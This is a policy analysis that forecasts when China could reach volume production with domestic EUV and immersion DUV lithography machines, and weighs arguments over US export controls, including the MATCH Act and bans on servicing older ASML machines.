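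It calculates each date in two ways. The industry method measures how long the global industry took to go from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, then adds that period to the year China started. The product method finds the ASML machine that most resembles China's current one, then adds the time ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to commercial use.

| Technology and method | Period in the global industry | Added to | Result |
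|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, industry | 1997–2020: 23 years | 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 1997–2020: 23 years | 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 2008–2020: 12 years | 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product | 2006–2020: 14 years | 2025 | 2039 |
| Immersion DUV, industry | 1988–2018: 30 years | 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, industry | 1991–2018: 27 years | 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product | 2007–2015: 8 years | 2025 | 2033 |
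| Immersion DUV, product | 2007–2018: 11 years | 2025 | 2036 |

In the industry method for EUV, the 23 years run from the founding of EUV LLC, an American research consortium, to TSMC's first commercial 5 nm chips. China's starting date is less clear. It might be 2015, when the government's "Made in China 2025" plan made EUV a goal, or 2021, after the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC and Huawei had begun to build up Chinese toolmakers.

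The product method compares the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. The AI Futures Project rejects a comparison with ASML's more complete 2010 prototype because the Chinese machine relies on foreign parts.

For immersion DUV, the industry method starts from early DUV machines abroad and from SMEE's founding in 2002 and its first 248 nm machine in 2011. The product method compares Yuliangsheng's machine with ASML's 2007 machine. The resulting dates are later than UBS's range of 2028 to 2031, partly because UBS does not require the machines to make 7 nm chips. The AI Futures Project also published its forecast in June 2026, a month before the first reports that Aishengna had begun small-scale production.

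### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Small changes in the start and end dates chosen for EUV development move the forecast by several years. ASML joined the EUV consortium in 1999, and TSMC and Samsung were using EUV for 7 nm chips by 2019. Those dates put development at 20 years instead of 23, and the industry method then gives 2035 to 2041. A longer estimate of development time is just as defensible, because the consortium built on research from the 1980s.

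The forecast depends even more on which ASML machine the Shenzhen machine is compared to. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its company history calls the NXE:3100 of 2010 its first EUV prototype. If the Shenzhen machine is like the 2001 prototype, commercial production comes 19 years later, in 2044, compared with 2035 if it is like the NXE:3100. Since nobody has reported that the Shenzhen machine has printed a pattern, the 2001 comparison is at least as plausible as the 2010 one.

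All these ranges also assume that China succeeds. ASML is the only company that has made EUV work commercially, so its history shows only how long a successful effort took. Ahn notes that Nikon and Canon, which long dominated lithography, "never cracked EUV". A full forecast would therefore include some probability that China takes much longer than ASML did, or never succeeds.

On the other hand, China may need less time because ASML has shown what works. As an illustration, suppose China needs exactly half as long:

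- **Product method:** 6 or 7 years after 2025, which gives 2031 or 2032.
- **Industry method, starting in 2021:** 11.5 years, which gives mid-2032.
- **Industry method, starting in 2015:** 11.5 years, which gives mid-2026.

The last date has passed without a Chinese EUV machine in commercial production. If China's effort began in 2015, it is too late for China to finish in half the time.

The product method also shows how fast China must be to meet a given date. Volume production in 2030 would come five years after the prototype, which is 36 to 42 per cent of the time ASML and its customers took. Reaching it by the end of 2032, as Metaculus users expected, would mean taking 57 to 67 per cent of that time. Meeting the 2030 date would be an extraordinary achievement, while the end of 2032 would still be fast but is much easier to imagine for a country copying a known design.

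### Reasons to expect faster progress

The AI Futures Project treats its dates as a starting point and gives reasons to move them earlier or later. China's clearest advantage is that it can skip ASML's dead ends, such as trying liquid xenon as the fuel for the light source before turning to tin. But ASML did some of this exploring before it shipped its demonstration machines in 2006, and the product method's 12-year estimate already leaves those years out. Skipping the dead ends should therefore shorten the 23-year estimate by more than the 12-year one.

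Former ASML employees can supply knowledge that isn't in published research. In 2021 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked seven semiconductor experts what held China back in chipmaking equipment. They rated skilled people about as highly as investment, blueprints and machines to study combined. SMIC advanced quickly after Liang Mong Song arrived with engineers from TSMC and Samsung. China has also hacked ASML several times, according to the AI Futures Project.

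Salvaged parts let the Shenzhen team experiment while Chinese suppliers catch up, but they cannot support large-scale production. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that a complete smuggled machine could reveal how components work and how ASML arranged them, but would not give China all the experience needed to integrate the parts, maintain the machine and manage its suppliers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this, and its records list 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China, as 凤凰网 reported.

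State money may be a bigger advantage. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the third phase of China's national chip fund aims to invest $48 billion and has given priority to chipmaking equipment. That is far more than the €6 billion ASML spent on EUV research, but the fund serves the whole chip industry, and ASML's figure leaves out some of what its suppliers spent. Certainty may help Chinese suppliers more than the money does. They know that EUV works and that the state wants it, whereas ASML's suppliers had to invest without knowing whether it would pay off.

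The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese firms might want more than 100 EUV machines a year. By comparison, ASML delivered 44 in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026, according to 凤凰网.

AI could speed up the research in ways that we can't predict from ASML's history. EUV machines need millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run others faster. Engineers would still have to polish mirrors, run light sources for months and print real wafers, so AI is unlikely to shorten every stage equally.

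### Reasons to expect slower progress

ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. One poor component can hold back the whole machine. Zeiss and Trumpf were already world leaders in optics and lasers when the EUV effort began, whereas many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories and have little experience of commercial production.

TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, mask and vacuum environment each need around ten years of development to approach volume production. If Chinese teams can develop all four in parallel, the whole effort would take about a decade. It would take longer if one part has to wait for another, for instance if the optics team cannot finish its tests until it has a stable light source.

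Chinese toolmakers also have little experience in working factories. ASML developed EUV so closely with TSMC that the TSMC director responsible for it described the two companies as "one team". TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going. SMIC is younger and much smaller, with less experience making the most advanced chips. When a wafer comes out badly, its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused the fault. Low yields would make this even harder by leaving fewer good wafers for testing.

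Export controls add to the difficulty by restricting the advanced deposition, etching and measuring machines that a factory would need to test an EUV scanner at 5 nm. Ahn adds that masks, photoresists and pellicles (thin films that protect the mask from dust) must all work with the machine. He says controlling particles and the hydrogen inside the scanner takes decades of know-how.

Most of China's advantages help it build a machine that works at all, while most of the obstacles are in making it work every day. That second task took ASML and TSMC a decade, from a prototype in 2010 to 5 nm production in 2020, with new machines in 2013, 2015 and 2017. China could therefore make its first working chips with EUV soon after 2030 and still be years from volume production. The late 2030s remain a sensible central estimate for that, though the early 2030s are possible if China's advantages also shorten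 the step from prototype to production.

### What progress in DUV implies for EUV

Success with immersion DUV would show that China can build precise stages, alignment systems and control software, which EUV machines also need. It would also give toolmakers and chipmakers practice solving problems together. The AI Futures Project would therefore see it as a good sign if SMIC had many Chinese immersion machines in its production lines. The few machines built so far are much weaker evidence. An analyst quoted by Euronext in July 2026 said that performance "over thousands of wafer runs" is what counts.

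Even a reliable immersion machine would not solve the hardest parts of EUV, which are the mirrors, the tin-plasma light source, the reflective mask and the vacuum. Nikon and Canon built successful DUV machines but never brought an EUV machine to market.

The date of China's first immersion machines is also a poor basis for predicting when it will have EUV machines. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, and its customers began using EUV commercially about 15 years later. But ASML had joined the EUV consortium in 1999, so it was developing both technologies at once. China is also developing both at once, so a delay in one programme need not mean an equal delay in the other.

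## How long can export controls hold, according to CSIS, CNAS and their critics?

The ban on selling EUV machines to China will probably keep much of its effect into the 2030s. It already restricts China less than its designers hoped, because SMIC makes AI chips with older machines. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) want to prevent this by stopping the sale and servicing of immersion DUV machines. Some CSIS analysts think export controls delay China only briefly and push it to develop its own equipment faster.

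### From a forecast to a policy

An export ban works as long as the buyer can neither build the machine nor get similar results without it. The ban has about 12 years left if China reaches volume production with its own EUV machines in 2038, or about six if it does so in 2032. Even then, the ban would weaken gradually, because China would still need enough machines to equip its factories.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that China would not match ASML's most advanced machines for 10 to 15 years, and that it would remain "extremely reliant" on foreign equipment until then. His source was the remark by ASML's chief executive about how far China lags. If that remark describes how far China is behind ASML, rather than how long it will take to catch up, it is compatible with Chinese commercial production as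 early as 2029. McGuire may therefore have overstated how long the ban will hold by several years.

McGuire's evidence that controls have worked so far is stronger. He said China's best chipmaking was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025.

### The case against selling older machines

In *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), which CNAS published two days after Reuters described the Shenzhen prototype, Michelle Nie and Janet Egan of CNAS and Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation wrote that the prototype would not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest. They considered China's access to immersion DUV machines more urgent. Reuters' sources had given 2030 as a realistic date for the first working chips, so commercial viability would probably come later. The EUV ban would then hold longer than CNAS assumed, which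 strengthens the case for focusing first on the older DUV machines.

Current rules ban sales to all of China for only the most advanced immersion machines. Sales of the rest are barred only to certain companies, so most Chinese firms can still buy them, and a barred company may get machines through one that isn't. China bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, according to McGuire, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. CNAS accepts that multipatterning is slow and wasteful and produces worse chips, but worries that China could make up for their lower quality by producing more of them, since it can supply the extra electricity that less efficient chips need.

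CNAS also wants ASML to stop servicing the machines it has already sold to China. It cites one unnamed expert who said ASML's tools need maintenance from the company about every six months, and concludes that the Chinese fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it. Fedasiuk and Torres make a similar proposal for AEI and cite CNAS for the same interval. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML.

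Nobody has tested how much a servicing ban would hurt Chinese chipmaking. Fedasiuk and Torres mention reports that Chinese engineers have built their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines, so they may be able to do some of the maintenance too. A ban could still do damage if they did it badly, because multipatterning depends on good overlay.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill along these lines on 2 April 2026. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) explains what the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would do as introduced:

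- It would prohibit the sale and servicing of critical tools, including immersion DUV machines, to advanced chip factories in China. Factories under American or allied control could carry on buying.
- It would block imports, servicing and technical support for SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Hua Hong and CXMT would face such restrictions for the first time.
- It would give allied governments 150 days to show enough progress in aligning their own controls. After that, the commerce secretary would have to impose American ones, though a national security waiver could buy more time for talks.

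The American controls would rely on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. The rule can apply to ASML's machines partly because their light sources come from Cymer in California. The United States already applies such a rule to chipmaking equipment, but McGuire notes that it exempts 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

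The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In November, Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners. According to 凤凰网, Dutch members of parliament have backed the government, and some want European measures to protect the company.

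CNAS expects allies to object but thinks the benefits justify the diplomatic strain. It also concedes that the allies have a fair complaint, since Washington wants their companies to give up Chinese revenue while American firms still sell some advanced AI chips to China.

The MATCH Act had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it may be close. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to that bill, apparently the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

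On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If these are the same three bills as in July, the MATCH Act is one of them, though its wording may have changed, since 凤凰网 described the text as still under negotiation in late November. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would partly answer the allies' complaint.

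### Disagreement within CSIS

Several CSIS analyses support different conclusions about how long controls will last. Wentz and Lin, two research interns who wrote before the news of the Shenzhen prototype, treat Chinese announcements as mostly exaggerated. Their main example is Xizhi, a machine from Hangzhou that Chinese media presented as a way around the export controls. Xizhi draws circuits directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons, one point at a time, which is useful for research but far too slow for mass production. Wentz and Lin argue that local governments, universities and firms overstate such achievements to win recognition and money from Beijing.

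This is a good reason to doubt press releases, but it applies less well to the Shenzhen prototype, which nobody announced. CNAS's remark that Beijing has often overstated its breakthroughs in chipmaking equipment also applies less well to the prototype, for the same reason.

Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which uses information up to November 2024, quotes a Chinese government roadmap from September 2015 that called for Chinese production of immersion DUV machines before 2025 and of EUV machines before 2030. American controls on chipmaking equipment came later, so they can't have created China's ambition to make its own machines. If reports that small-scale production of immersion machines began in 2026 are right, China missed the first deadline by more than a year.

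Allen concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up, and that the United States should make China's effort as expensive and complicated as possible. He also warns against half measures, which in his view give China nearly as much reason to invest as strict controls would, but bring far fewer of the benefits.

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell are much more sceptical. In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they called the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and urged the United States to spend more on its own chip research. But they thought controls could work better for equipment than for chips, because smugglers can hide chips inside a server, while chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain. Their 2026 article, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus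 from Allied Chip Export Controls*, argues that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance.

### Do tighter controls speed China up?

ASML agrees with them. According to 凤凰网, it has called the MATCH Act a bad idea and warned that a forced blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment. ASML would lose a lot of money under the bill, so its warning needs support from other evidence.

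The best support for the view that export controls help Chinese toolmakers is the rise in their share of their home market. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell put it at 10 to 15 per cent before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. They also write that Beijing had pressed companies for years to buy Chinese chips, with little success, because foreign chips generally performed better. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, since they might lose access to high-end foreign chips. Chipmakers may have switched to Chinese equipment for a similar reason. That would help Chinese toolmakers, which need to see how their machines perform in working factories to improve them.

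The figures don't show how much of the rise the controls caused. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell think the gains probably come mostly from equipment for older nodes. The biggest were in etching and thin-film deposition, where Chinese firms now supply 40 per cent of the market, while lithography lags far behind. According to Allen, research spending by China's listed toolmakers was already growing very fast before the controls, and its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021.

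Stockpiling may also have distorted Chinese toolmakers' market share. Chinese chipmakers bought foreign machines early because they expected more controls, and in July 2024 ASML's chief executive said they would probably buy fewer while they absorbed the ones they had. For example, if Chinese factories bought $10 billion of domestic equipment and $30 billion of foreign equipment in one year, the domestic share would be 25 per cent. If foreign purchases fell to $18.6 billion the next year and domestic purchases stayed the same, the domestic share would rise to 35 per cent.

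CNAS responds to the argument that export controls accelerate China's push for self-sufficiency by saying "that ship has sailed". It says China has pursued self-sufficiency for over a decade and new restrictions won't change that. It also says that without ASML's maintenance, China would have to divide its few lithography experts between keeping old machines running and developing new ones. In its April article, CNAS also argues that Chinese engineers learn from the machines they import. The Shenzhen project supports this, since its team took parts from older ASML machines.

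CNAS is right about the goal, but China can still put more effort into reaching it. Allen accepts that controls increased China's desire for its own equipment, though he doesn't think this proves that they sped up its progress. One of his examples is YMTC, which in 2019 had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working full-time on replacing American technology, even though no significant American controls applied to the company at the time. If fear of controls is enough to start such an effort, the debate over the MATCH Act has probably already had some of the effect ASML warns about, whether or not Congress passes it.

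Whether a ban speeds up China's own toolmaking also depends on the machine. China hasn't been able to buy an EUV scanner, so a ban on immersion DUV machines can add little to its reasons for building one. It could even slow the EUV project by cutting off a source of parts and taking engineers away. The argument that a ban speeds up development is more convincing for immersion DUV. SMIC can still get ASML's machines and uses them for production, and a ban would make it a captive customer for Shanghai's toolmakers.

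Those toolmakers could not replace ASML quickly. Aishengna reportedly plans to build about 20 machines in 2027, and even at that rate it would need four and a half years to build as many as China bought from ASML in 2024. A ban would therefore reduce China's capacity for several years, but might leave it with a stronger lithography industry afterwards. It will appeal more to people who expect the next few years to decide who leads in AI than to people who worry about the late 2030s.

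### Do older machines already undercut the EUV ban?

Fedasiuk and Torres write that China's DUV machines will "almost certainly" be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. This seems hard to reconcile with *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which forecasts that China will make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as American companies that year.

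The two estimates measure different things. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate how many dies the machines could print, while IAPS describes actual output. Each of Huawei's leading AI chips needs two processor dies, plus memory and packaging. IAPS writes of the number of chips, but its percentage makes sense only as a share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but that they will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power because each chip is much weaker.

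| Source | What it measures, for 2026 | China or Huawei | Comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and Torres | Logic dies that China's machines could print | Millions | None | None |
| Epoch AI | AI chips made | 1.5 million | Nvidia, 5.9 million | 25% |
| Epoch AI | Computing power, in Nvidia H100 chips | 880,000 | Nvidia, 23 million | Under 4% |
| CFR | Computing power | 2 million chips, a generous assumption | Nvidia | 4% |
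| Institute for Progress | Computing power, in Nvidia B300 chips | 62,000 to 160,000 | United States, 6.89 million | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| IAPS | AI chips, unit unclear | Not given | American companies | 1% to 2% |

The CFR figure comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress estimate appears in a paper by David Feith on the Hudson Institute's website, and IAPS may be using the same estimate. The shares differ partly because some compare Huawei with Nvidia alone and others with all American production. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of the American-led chip industry's, so their report and IAPS's agree about the present, but AEI is more worried about how fast China could expand.

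Fedasiuk and Torres also give Huawei's target for 2026, which is 1.6 million dies. That would include enough dies for about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, according to a report that SemiWiki reposted. IEEE ComSoc notes that the target includes dies Huawei already had in stock, so SMIC does not have to make all of them in 2026.

Printing the target of 1.6 million good dies would not strain SMIC much. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², the size used in Huawei's best chip of 2025. If only 20 per cent worked, the target would take 100,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month, enough to meet the target in less than two months. Tom's Hardware implies a starting point closer to 20,000 a month, at which it would take five months.

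The tighter limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Half will use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year.

Cutting SMIC off from new immersion machines would therefore have little effect on Huawei's output of AI chips at first. The MATCH Act might affect that output sooner through CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is expanding its HBM production and would face such restrictions for the first time.

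A sales ban would matter more to SMIC's later growth. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims to raise its 7 and 5 nm production to 100,000 wafers a month within two years and to 500,000 by 2030. If each wafer needs 34 immersion exposures, ASML's count for 7 nm, and a scanner handles 275 wafers an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time, growing from 100,000 to 500,000 wafers a month would take about 97 more scanners. The number would probably be higher, because 5 nm chips need extra exposures. At the 2024 rate, China could buy 97 scanners from ASML in little more than a year. Aishengna, making 20 a year, would need almost five years to supply them, even if its machines were as fast as ASML's.

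More wafers, however, would not make up for the lack of EUV. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, with Nvidia's supply of usable HBM falling from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply to 11 times. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about three times to nine over the same period, partly because TSMC can pack transistors more densely than SMIC can without EUV. The EUV ban may constrain China's AI chips more in 2028 than it does now.
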